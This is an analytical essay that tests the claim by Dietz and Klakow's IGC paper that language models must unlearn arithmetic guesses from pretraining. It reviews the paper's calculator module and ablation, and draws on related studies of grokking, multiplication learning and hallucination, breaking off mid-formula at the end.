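# Do language models have to unlearn guesses from pretraining when a correct method is added later?

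## The claim and the steps of the argument

A language model learns by predicting text, and some of that text contains the results of calculations. Suppose a training document includes the sentence "324 times 87332 is 28295568". The model must predict the digits after "is" from the words before them. It has no calculator, and the earlier text doesn't work out the product. It can only pass the words through a fixed stack of layers and assign a probability to each possible continuation.

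*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, Saarland University, January 2025) uses this product as a sample task. The paper is mostly about a new calculator that sits inside a language model, but a paragraph comparing it with other methods makes a broader claim about how models learn. Dietz and Klakow argue that during pretraining the model has to learn to guess results it cannot compute. When its developers later give it a correct way to calculate, it "has to unlearn these heuristics again", and until it does, the old guesses slow its training and make what it learns less general. If they are right, developers should add correct methods much earlier than they usually do.

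### How developers train a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. The model is given a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words, parts of words or short runs of digits). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make each next token more probable given the ones before it. Llama 3.1, the model that Dietz and Klakow worked with, splits numbers from left to right into groups of up to three digits, so the answer above consists of three tokens: 282, 955 and 68. The model has to predict 282 first, although people who multiply on paper start with the last digits.

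Post-training covers everything after pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its main methods. In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers train the model further on chosen examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. This works well in mathematics because a program can often check the answer.

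Dietz and Klakow discuss three ways to give a model a correct procedure for arithmetic, and they class all three as late additions. The first is a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, so that one large product becomes many small ones. The second is a tool call, which is output that a surrounding program treats as a request, for example to a calculator, before inserting the result into the text. The third is a new component that developers build into the network. The Integrated Gated Calculator, which gives the paper its name, picks out the two numbers and the operator from the model's internal activity, calculates exactly, and passes the digits back through gates that can close when a text needs no arithmetic. *Sketchpad* (2026) describes a similar arithmetic module, but the software running the model sets its gate from outside. When the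 gate is set to zero, the modified model behaves exactly like the original.

The phrase "added after pretraining" is imprecise when there is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which trained the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), calls this stage mid-training. Its largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained with the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. The team chose to include agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model acting on a task, in that text rather than hold them back for post-training. Early and late are therefore matters of degree, and the argument depends on whether the model is trained on the correct procedure before or after it has formed its guesses.

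### The five steps

Dietz and Klakow make their case in a few sentences. Taken apart, it has five steps.

1. During pretraining the model cannot carry out the calculation whose result it must predict.
2. It therefore learns plausible guesses.
3. When developers add a correct procedure later, the guesses remain.
4. The guesses slow training and harm generalisation.
5. Adding the procedure early, during pretraining, would avoid this.

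Step 1 leads to step 2 because of the training objective. Pretraining favours any change that makes the right tokens more probable, and a rough idea of the answer is better than none. A guess here means an answer that is plausible given the input but did not come from a method that guarantees it. For 324 times 87332, a good guess would be an eight-digit number beginning with 28. The learned rules behind such answers are heuristics, which can be right often but not always, though some never fail. For example, the product must end in 8 because 4 times 2 is 8. Dietz and Klakow call the heuristics "incorrect", which describes the complete answer better than its parts.

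In step 3, "unlearn" means to lose a heuristic through further training. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "unlearning" often means deliberately deleting particular data from a model.) *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same way. In that study, people and small neural networks sorted eight cartoon insects into good and bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, gives the right label for six of the insects and the wrong label for the other two. A learner who has settled on the one-feature rule has to get past it, which the paper calls unlearning, before the exceptions make sense.

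In step 3, "remain" can mean two things. A heuristic might stay in the weights and keep biasing the answer towards the guess, or it might stay in the weights while later training stops it from affecting the output, which is suppression. Only the first meaning clearly implies that the guess competes with the calculator to determine the answer.

Step 4 contains two separate harms. The model needs more training before it uses the new procedure well, and it generalises worse, meaning that it is less accurate on inputs that were not in the training data. Either harm could occur without the other. For example, a model might take twice as long to learn to use a calculator and then use it perfectly on every number. Dietz and Klakow assert both harms, writing of "a severe reduction in training speed and generalization ability". They base this on an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of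 a system to see what that part contributes. They are more careful in the section that reports the ablation, where they only "hypothesize" that interference between the two methods explains the result.

Step 5 is a proposal that Dietz and Klakow list under future work and did not try. They first present their module as the only one of the three methods that offers a solution to the problem, but then acknowledge that developers could pretrain a tool-using model with the same technique, though this would add tokens to every affected text.

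Even if this argument is right, a finished model may still do arithmetic correctly. Dietz and Klakow accept that a model with an external calculator can solve arithmetic problems of any complexity. The argument is about how hard it is to teach the model this ability, and how well the ability generalizes to cases that the later training did not cover.

### What "no access to ground truth" means

Step 1 is that during pretraining the model has no way to compute the result before its prediction is corrected. The text usually contains the right answer. In the example, the answer stands directly after "is", and the training process uses it to correct the model's prediction. Saying that the model has no access to ground truth (the correct answer used to check a prediction) during pretraining is therefore false if taken literally. Dietz and Klakow's statement that the model cannot know the true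 result during pretraining can be misread in the same way.

A model gains little from seeing the answer to a multiplication problem once. There are 81 million problems that multiply a three-digit number by a five-digit one, and correcting the model on one does little to improve its answer to another unless it already has a rule that covers both.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, give a general reason why text leaves models in this position. They describe web text as the compressed end product of human thinking, which states the conclusion but omits most of the reasoning. One of their sample problems asks for the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. The difference between n² and (n+1)² is 2n+1, so n is 17 and the answer is 18². A page that prints only the problem and the answer gives a model the correct answer to learn from,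 but not the algebra that produces it.

The writer may also have had an easier job than the predictor. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply the primes. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and must factor it, which is far harder. Yudkowsky adds that people may spend hours or days on a text that the model must predict with a fixed number of layers for each token. Commenters on the essay dispute how much this implies about the intelligence of such models. Step 1 depends only on the narrower point that a result can be easy to write down but too hard for the model to predict.

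The condition does not hold for all text. Textbooks print long multiplications line by line, and the pretraining data of *K2-Horizon* include a large collection of mathematical solutions. Where a passage spells out every small step, the model can often work out the next token from the ones just before it, so step 1 fails for that passage. The argument therefore applies fully only where a text goes straight from the question to the result.

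### Forgetting, and skills that were never there

Two other accounts of what goes wrong in late training sound much like this one.

Forgetting is the opposite problem, in which finetuning a model on a narrow task can damage skills it already had. *Sketchpad* includes a gate that can switch its module off, on the grounds that finetuning for arithmetic harms other abilities. In Dietz and Klakow's account, an old habit hurts the new skill, so some forgetting of the old heuristics would be welcome. Rubruck and colleagues find both effects in their insect task. Learners who begin with the simple rule have to get past it, while those who see many exceptions early and few later do worse on the exceptions at the end, which the paper interprets as possible forgetting.

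The other account is that late training may fail because the model lacks a skill for it to build on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a well-known contrast this way. The same RL method greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models, and the guide attributes the difference to whether the base model already had self-correcting behaviour that the rewards could reinforce. This explanation does not require Llama to have learned a bad habit that later training would have to remove.

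The two accounts are hard to tell apart because, under both, a late addition works poorly and an early one works better. They differ in what would fix the problem. If a habit is interfering, a model without it should learn the procedure faster than a model with it, even when neither has any other preparation. If the model instead lacks a skill, removing the habit makes no difference, and the developers have to supply the skill.

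### Where the argument is open to doubt

Steps 1 and 2 seem sound for cases where the model has to give a large product immediately. It would be odd if a system trained to predict digits learned nothing about which digits are likely, though one can dispute how much worked arithmetic the training text contains and how good the heuristics are.

Step 3 is less certain. Further training changes the weights, and it might quickly erase a heuristic once a better source of answers is available, or leave it in place with no effect on the output. The model's answers may be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internals.

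Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. A guess can persist without doing harm, because the model might learn a rule as simple as "use the calculator's digits whenever there are any". The guess could even help, since a model that already has a sense of how large a product should be may find it easier to learn where a calculator's output belongs. Establishing the step requires taking two models that differ only in whether they hold the guesses and later adding the same correct method to both. Such a pair is hard to produce, because pretraining that leaves out the guesses tends to leave out other things too, such as familiarity with numbers.

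Step 5 could be true even if steps 3 and 4 are false. Dietz and Klakow give a second reason for including a calculator in pretraining, which is that the model could practice using exact results as a subroutine in harder problems over trillions of tokens. That benefit would exist even if guesses never interfered with anything. An experiment in which adding the calculator early works better would therefore support the proposal, but it wouldn't show whether unlearning contributed to the result.

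## The calculator experiment behind the claim

Dietz and Klakow offer only one experiment for their claim about unlearning, which tests their own module, the Integrated Gated Calculator (IGC). They added it to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta had already pretrained and finetuned to follow instructions. They froze Llama's weights and trained only the module's 17 million weights.

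### From the question to the answer

Each of Llama's layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. The IGC sits after the first layer, where it reads the activations of the question and changes those of the answer. Dietz and Klakow tried it at several layers and got their best results near the first.

The module runs once per question, when the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the question is already complete. If the module had to choose its numbers halfway through a question, they write, it could only learn to guess.

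The first of the two trainable parts, the Input Mapping, starts from the token at that switch and uses attention, the mechanism language models use to move information between tokens, to find the tokens that hold the calculation. It has to turn a question of any length into a fixed form, with a set number of digit positions for each number and one of four operators. For each position, it assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 and to a placeholder for positions the number doesn't fill. From "What is 324 times 87332?" it should produce 324 and 87332, each followed by placeholders, and the multiplication operator.

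The numbers are aligned at the left because Llama splits 87332 into the tokens 873 and 32, so the fourth digit is always the first digit of the second token, whatever the number's length. If the module aligned numbers at the right, as people do on paper, a digit's place within its token would depend on the length of the number. Dietz and Klakow also tried right alignment, and in many cases the module failed to converge or did no better than ordinary finetuning, although the base model and its pretraining were the same.

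The calculator comes next and has no trainable parameters. It takes the most probable digit at each position and the most probable operator, converts the digits into whole numbers, calculates exactly, and splits the result back into digits. It handles results of up to ten digits, which is enough for any product of two five-digit numbers. The calculator runs on the same graphics processor as the model, so the model needs no outside tool.

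The second trainable part, the Output Mapping, carries the digits of the result back into the activations of the tokens that follow the switch. It computes a separate gate weight for each token, and a weight near zero leaves the activation almost unchanged. The altered activations then run through the remaining layers of Llama, which are still frozen, and the model writes 282, 955 and 68 as it would any other text. Dietz and Klakow also ran the trained module on tasks without arithmetic and found that it did no damage, although those tasks came from templates that were easy to recognise.

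### A step that blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would rise or fall with a small change to each weight. Training computes the gradient backwards, from the error at the output through each earlier operation, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires each operation to respond to small changes.

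The calculator uses the most probable digit in each position, so small changes in the probabilities usually leave its answer unchanged. Suppose the Input Mapping gives the last digit of 324 a 60% chance of being 4. Raising that to 70% has no effect, because the calculator still uses 4 and the product stays at 28,295,568. If 9 becomes the most probable digit, the calculator uses 329 and the product jumps to 28,732,228. The product's rate of change is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the ordinary error in the predicted answer provides no gradient for improving the Input Mapping.

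Dietz and Klakow get around this with an auxiliary loss, a second measure of error that applies only to the Input Mapping. They label every training question with its two numbers and operator, and penalise the Input Mapping when its probabilities differ from the labels. The penalty is cross-entropy, which equals −log p when the module gives the correct digit a probability of p, or about 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.01 for p = 0.99. The Output Mapping comes after the calculator, so the ordinary loss trains it as usual.

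During training, they also replace the calculator's output with the correct result, so that the Output Mapping can learn from the right digits while the Input Mapping still misreads the questions. They write that this is not strictly necessary but speeds up training. An ordinary finetuned model gets neither the labels nor a ready-made result to copy, which matters for any comparison between the two.

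### Accuracy on BigBench Arithmetic

BigBench Arithmetic is part of a large public collection of tests for language models. Its problems are sums, differences, products and quotients of numbers with up to five digits, always in the same short template. Dietz and Klakow trained the IGC on only 10,000 synthetic examples. They also tried other templates and saw no difference in performance. For comparison, they trained an ordinary adapter for Llama on the same data. An adapter is a small trainable network that modifies the activations of a frozen model, and this one had as many parameters as the IGC.

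| Task | Llama with the IGC | Llama with an ordinary adapter | PaLM, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Addition | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Division | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

PaLM is a Google model with more than 500 billion parameters. It was not finetuned for the test and was given only worked examples in the prompt. Its column shows its best score across different numbers of examples, while the other two columns show averages. The adapter is therefore the fairer comparison. It scores nearly as well on addition, but its accuracy drops sharply on multiplication.

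Even with an exact calculator, the IGC gets one or two answers in a hundred wrong, and these errors must come from reading the question or writing the result. Dietz and Klakow attribute the slightly lower score on division to the benchmark's numbers being chosen differently from those in their training data.

Neural networks can learn to multiply, despite the adapter's score of 0.22. *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier models that reached near-perfect accuracy on multiplication after training on synthetic data, though their developers tested them only on arithmetic. The IGC experiment used just 10,000 samples, while about 10 billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits exist. Dietz and Klakow themselves write that this is too few samples for a normal model to learn to generalise.

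### The ablation

Dietz and Klakow trained three versions of the module on the same frozen Llama to find out what the calculator contributes. The first was the IGC as described. The second was a hybrid, in which the Input Mapping has an extra output that bypasses the calculator and goes straight to the Output Mapping. Every operation along this shortcut responds to small changes in its input, so the ordinary loss can train it end to end, as in normal finetuning. The third version had the shortcut but no calculator. They trained each version several times with different random seeds.

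Every run started at zero accuracy because Llama made trivial formatting mistakes in its answers, then improved quickly as the model learned the format. The calculator alone converged within 70 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then stayed stable, with nearly the same final accuracy for every seed. With the shortcut alone, accuracy stopped improving once the model had learned the format, and ended at the same level as with the ordinary adapter. The hybrids varied widely from run to run, and their final accuracy was lower overall than that of the calculator alone. The paper plots the hybrid runs but gives no average for them.

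Dietz and Klakow propose "overfitting and destructive interference" as the explanation. Overfitting means learning details of the training examples that don't hold for other inputs. They write that the finetuned path converges faster than the calculator but generalises poorly.

The paper doesn't spell out the mechanism, but it may work as follows. The shortcut soon gives acceptable answers to many of the training questions. The remaining error on those questions is small, so the gradient is also small and does little to make the Output Mapping rely on the calculator's digits. On new questions the shortcut is often wrong, and its output competes with the calculator's. Because the module explicitly represents the numbers it reads and the gates it opens, one could check whether each wrong answer from a hybrid arose because the calculator received the wrong numbers or because the shortcut overrode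 a correct result. The paper doesn't report such a check.

The paper first presents interference as a hypothesis and later makes a firmer claim of harm, but it reports no new result in between. The conclusion still cites the ablation as empirical support for building the calculator in during pretraining. The claim about training speed has especially little support, since the results section describes lower and less consistent accuracy but gives no figure for how much longer a hybrid takes to train.

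### The same guesses in every version

All three versions contain the same Llama with the same pretrained arithmetic. Its weights were frozen during the experiment, so no version could unlearn a heuristic in the sense the argument intends. Dietz and Klakow mention this effect of freezing in another context. They write that gradients from the Input Mapping might encourage the rest of the model to represent numbers more readably, but that these gradients do not change the frozen parameters.

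The pretrained guesses can't by themselves explain why the hybrids did worse than the version with only the calculator, because both had those guesses. They differed in the shortcut. The calculator-only version, which reached 99%, is the closest match to the case that worries Dietz and Klakow, in which a model goes through all of pretraining without a calculator and receives one afterwards. The exact digits entered after the first layer, passed through every later layer, including whatever Llama uses to guess products, and nearly always came out right.

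The module may still have had to overcome the guesses, and this may have taken up some of the 70 epochs. That would be a case of suppression. But measuring the delay would require a matching model without the guesses, and Dietz and Klakow did not pretrain any model, with or without the calculator.

The source of the shortcut's wrong answers is less clear. Its weights were new, so any rules they contain date from finetuning. If those rules caused the errors, the hybrids show interference between two methods that were being learned at the same time, with no role for habits from pretraining. However, Dietz and Klakow suggest a different source for the shortcut-only version's plateau. They find the plateau unsurprising because pretraining probably already included basic arithmetic. On this reading, the shortcut mostly taught Llama how to format its answers, and Llama computed them using arithmetic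 it had learned in pretraining.

Some figures from Dugan and colleagues fit the second reading. They tested an unmodified Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model in the IGC experiment. It solved 97% of three-digit additions and 77% of five-digit additions, but only 17% of three-digit multiplications and 0.1% of five-digit multiplications. The adapter scored 95% on addition and 22% on multiplication across numbers of different lengths, which is in the range one would expect from a model that had learned the template and little new arithmetic. The match is rough because the tests used different model versions and different numbers.

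If that is right, many of the wrong answers in the version with only the shortcut come from pretraining, but that alone doesn't make the ablation a test of unlearning. Llama's pretrained arithmetic also doesn't consist only of guesses. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a general-purpose mechanism for addition inside Llama 3.1 8B, although *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the arithmetic of several language models as a "bag of heuristics".

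### Other explanations for the hybrids

The ablation does support a narrower claim. When a flexible trainable path and an exact calculator learn side by side from few examples, the result is worse and less predictable than with the calculator alone. But the calculator-only version also had the guesses from pretraining and still did better, which again counts against the larger claim. It weakens the argument that if a path with a head start of a few epochs does harm, guesses with a head start of trillions of tokens should do more.

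The small dataset may be enough to explain the hybrids' results. A path that can adapt freely to 10,000 examples can learn rules that work for those examples and fail elsewhere, whatever the model learned before. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that language models favour the simplest shortcuts that fit the statistics of an arithmetic dataset. They look at mappings from a few input digits to a single output digit, which are enough for the last digit of a product, but most output digits depend on far more of the input. A new path could learn many such weak rules in its first epochs. Training the hybrids on a much larger dataset would help test this explanation. If they then matched the calculator alone, overfitting would be enough to explain the original results.

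More data alone might not make the shortcut accurate, at least on multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch, partly to rule out any influence of pretrained knowledge. The networks trained on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers, eight times as many examples as the IGC had. With ordinary training, the network got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the complete products. It soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later learned the third from the end, but it never learned the four in the middle. A larger network with 12 layers did no better.

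The middle digits are hard because they depend on many products of single digits. The third digit from the end already depends on six, plus carries, and the number grows towards the middle. When Bai and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trained the small network to predict the running sum behind each digit, it reached 99%. A network can therefore get stuck on partial answers to multiplication without any guesses from pretraining, and training it on intermediate quantities can get it unstuck. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single row, an explanation that also doesn't involve pretraining. It reports that 321 parameters are enough with a two-dimensional layout and purely local steps.

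The shortcut also changes how the Input Mapping learns. With the calculator alone, its only training signal is the auxiliary loss, which rewards reading the numbers correctly. In a hybrid, the ordinary loss also reaches it through the shortcut and adjusts the same weights in whatever way makes the answer easier to predict. If the two losses conflict, the module may read the numbers less accurately, and the calculator will then correctly solve the wrong problem. This is also a kind of interference, but it could happen even in a model that had no arithmetic guesses to unlearn.

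### Related systems and later work

The system that Dugan and colleagues built half a year before the IGC shows that the old guesses matter little when they cannot reach the output. Like the IGC, it adds exact calculation to a frozen Llama. A trained component selects the operation based on the model's activations, a program takes the numbers directly from the text, and a trained switch controls whether each output token comes from the calculator or the model. The system made no mistakes on 9,000 single calculations, including seven-digit multiplications, none of which the unmodified Llama 3 8B solved.

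One old behavior did persist. Llama sometimes kept writing digits after the calculator had supplied a complete number, which made a correct result wrong. Dugan and colleagues stopped this without changing the model's weights, by inserting line breaks and a full stop after every calculated number.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the IGC ablation, a follow-up to it, or a model pretrained with the calculator. Dietz and Klakow promised to release their code once a venue accepted the paper, and the appendix repeats that promise in place of the code. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, an undated draft by Videla, describes a method similar to the IGC's reading step, which recovers the operation and the numbers from the activations of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama. The draft doesn't test interference.

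In the IGC paper, Dietz and Klakow rated chain of thought as unable to generalise on multiplication and division. *Sketchpad* mentions the IGC only in passing, but its own comparison bears on that rating. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all set to reason at length before answering, each solved all 120 multiplication problems in the *Sketchpad* test, with numbers of up to 20 digits. The scores don't show how much training that took, or whether a model without earlier guesses would have needed less.

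## Why prediction without calculation produces guesses

The first two steps of the argument concern only pretraining, so they can hold even if the IGC hybrids failed for some other reason. Step 1, that the model cannot do the calculation, is the harder one to defend, because small networks sometimes learn exact arithmetic from questions and answers alone. Step 2, that the model learns plausible guesses, follows from how training scores predictions.

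### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining scores predictions with cross-entropy, the same measure that Dietz and Klakow used for their Input Mapping. Let x be the text so far, y what comes next, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gave to y. The loss is the expected value of −log q(y|x), which in practice is its average over the training text. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A continuation that the model gave a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

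For most text, no model can bring the loss to zero. Many words could follow "My favourite colour is", and even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among them. But if a writer correctly states the product of 324 and 87332, only one number is possible. A perfect predictor would have zero loss there, so any loss a real model has comes from something it cannot compute or has not learned.

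Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that whether data look random depends on the observer's computing power. One of their examples is a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips without the secret starting value. They use the term time-bounded entropy for the part of the data that stays unpredictable to an observer with limited computing time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point about encrypted messages, which carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans but little that an eavesdropper can use. In the same way, the middle digits of a large product look close to random to a model that can't multiply, even though the question fully determines them.

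Suppose a model multiplying 324 by 87332 uses 324 and the first three digits of 87332 but ignores the final 32. It can't distinguish 100 questions, from 324 × 87300 to 324 × 87399. All 100 products begin with 28. The third digit is 2 in 46 of them and 3 in the other 54. The model's average loss on the third digit is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when it gives these digits probabilities of 46% and 54%. If it gives the 3 a probability of 99%, the average rises to 2.12 nats, because the loss is 4.6 nats whenever the digit is 2.

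Any limited predictor has the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs among the questions it can't tell apart. Pretraining therefore teaches the model a spread of probabilities over plausible answers, which becomes a single wrong number only when the model has to write an answer.

### The worked example

With one token per digit, as in older versions of Llama, a model makes eight predictions to write 28,295,568, and their losses add up.

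The length and three of the digits are easy to work out. Since 3.24 × 8.73 is more than 10, the product has eight digits, not seven. Rough multiplication gives the leading 28, and 4 × 2 gives the final 8. That leaves 2, 9, 5, 5 and 6 in the middle. If the model gives all ten digits an equal chance in each of those places, each place adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the loss. The five together add 5 ln 10, about 11.5 nats, and a model that picks them at random gets all five right on average once in 100,000 tries.

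Guessing all eight digits this way would give a loss of 18.4 nats, so the rough rules lower the loss by about 7 nats before the model has learned to multiply. The model can learn these rules one at a time, because the rule for the final digit lowers the loss by 2.3 nats whatever the model does with the other digits. The last two digits depend only on 24 × 32 = 768, so a model that learns this gets 68 and lowers the loss to 9.2 nats. The flat guess is also a simplification, since the leading digits of the two numbers already limit the third digit to 2 or 3.

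Step 2 follows from step 1 because each partial rule lowers the loss. Finzi and colleagues would count these rules as structure rather than randomness. They argue that a model can sometimes reuse structure from one task in another, so not everything a model learns by guessing is necessarily harmful.

Real models don't always learn the rules that look easiest. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested two sizes of Llama 2 and the similar model Mistral 7B on multiplication. To check how stable the answers were, the researchers ran the models repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. On products of two five-digit numbers, the larger Llama gave the correct first digit an average confidence of 0.86 but the correct last digit only 0.13. When the researchers supplied all the correct earlier digits, the figure for the last digit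 rose to 0.43.

In principle, the last digit should be easier than the first, because it needs only one multiplication of single digits, while the first can depend on the whole calculation. Gambardella and colleagues give a 20-digit number whose square begins with 9, although the square of the next number begins with 1. They think the models probably round, for example by treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400, which is enough to get the first digit right in most cases. The models got the last digit wrong partly because they often ended the number too soon. So the final 8 in the example is easy to compute, but a given model may not have learned to compute it.

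### Could training find the algorithm?

The main objection to step 1 is that the right answers are in the text. The loss doesn't favour guesses over algorithms, since each guess at the middle digits adds 11.5 nats and a model that learned to multiply would avoid all of that. Saying that the model cannot know the true result means assuming that it won't learn to calculate it during training.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right and most of the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes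 through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network did it. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two rotations, and dropping any full turn leaves the remainder. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct. It adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2, because the five waves all peak together only at the correct answer. Removing these five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly.

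This exact method grew gradually in the weights while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. The network generalised fully only after weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, had removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network did not switch from memorising to generalising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the current explanation as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which the penalty favours the more efficient circuit.

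So a network can learn an exact procedure from answers alone, and step 1 is not true of arithmetic in general. But the network's training was very different from pretraining. The network had no other task, and it saw each of its roughly 3,800 training pairs about 10,000 times before it generalised. Pretraining text contains only a small part of the 81 million products of a three-digit and a five-digit number, mixed with everything else people write about. An algorithm that lowers the loss by a few nats on rare sentences has to compete in training with everything else that lowers the loss.

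Results from earlier language models fit this. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that GPT-3 could add two- and three-digit numbers, and some larger ones that may be common in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321, but did poorly on other large numbers. The models in the survey were more accurate with numbers that appeared more often in their training text, whereas the accuracy of a general method for addition would not depend on how common the numbers were.

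### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

Multiplication is a harder test than modular addition. Bai and colleagues show that a small network can implement the method but doesn't learn it with ordinary training. Trained this way, their two-layer network stalled at 81% of digits correct. Getting four of the eight digits right every time and guessing the rest uniformly at random would give 55%, so the network's guesses for the middle digits were better than random.

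The calculation itself is ordinary long multiplication done column by column. For 324 × 87332 it looks like this:

| Place | Products of single digits | Carry from the right | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 4×2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 4×3 + 2×2 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 4×3 + 2×3 + 3×2 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Thousands | 4×7 + 2×3 + 3×3 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 4×8 + 2×7 + 3×3 | 4 | 59 | 9 |
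| Hundred thousands | 2×8 + 3×7 | 5 | 42 | 2 |
| Millions | 3×8 | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| Ten millions | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last digit of the running sum is the digit to write, and the remaining digits are the carry for the next column, so a network that has the running sum needs nothing else from the columns to the right.

To find out how a network could do this internally, Bai and colleagues trained a second two-layer network on the same problems. At first, its training examples included the written steps of the calculation. In each epoch, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of those steps, until only the question and the answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy.

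They then traced the network's attention. In the first layer, four attention heads work in parallel. Each reads a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at the current token, so different tokens hold different products. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer reads the few tokens that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, these are the three products in the hundreds column and the products in the columns to its right. The paper compares this to caching and retrieving.

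A simple linear readout could recover the running sum much more accurately from this network's activations than from the ordinary network's. When the researchers changed one digit of a question, they also found that in the ordinary network, unlike in this one, some input digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not.

Bai and colleagues describe the ordinary network as stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces its loss. Once it had learned the outer digits, only the middle digits still produced a gradient, but their loss stopped falling. This is likely because learning part of the method barely improves the predictions. A network that adds up most of the products in a column but misses one will still usually get the digit wrong, so it can't learn the method gradually, as it can the rule for the final digit.

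The running-sum objective, which took a two-layer network to 99%, avoids this problem. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and penalised it for missing the correct running sum at each digit. The network developed a similar pattern of storing and retrieving products without seeing any written steps. So it always had enough capacity but lacked a training signal for the intermediate results. Ordinary text that goes straight from the question to the product doesn't provide one.

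The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an article about the study, says that a standard model stays stuck however long it trains or however large it gets. Newer work shows that this depends on how the problem is written. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks on a million products of four-digit numbers, with no written steps and no extra objective. The network got 1% of the products right when the digits were run together, but three runs with a space between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

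Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the network a place to work out the next digit, whereas without it the same token has to represent one digit and predict the next. They found that the network encodes the carry there as a position on a ring. When they replaced the activations at one space with those from a problem with a different carry, the network usually wrote the digit that fitted the new carry. The comparison is limited because they trained the version without spaces only once and haven't yet tested why the spaces help.

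Other changes help too. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports that writing the answer from the last digit to the first makes carrying easier, but this alone helped little when both numbers had several digits. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, the 2024 study reached 99.9% accuracy on five-digit numbers by combining several such techniques. *On the Mirage* trained a tiny network on single steps of long multiplication. The network made no errors in tests on numbers with up to 4,096 binary digits, although its training numbers had at most six.

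These results support only a weaker version of step 1. A model can learn to multiply from examples, but ordinary text usually contains too few of them, in an unhelpful format and without the intermediate results, so a model trained on it learns the easy digits and guesses the others. This weaker version is still enough for step 2. It also means that the guesses come from particular features of the training text, some of which developers could change without adding a calculator, for example by including worked steps.

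### The same argument for facts

Arithmetic is a special case of a wider question, which is why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing a correct statement with the seemingly easier job of recognising one. Suppose a test mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and one labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then, for the model's own output,

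error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of errors) − δ.

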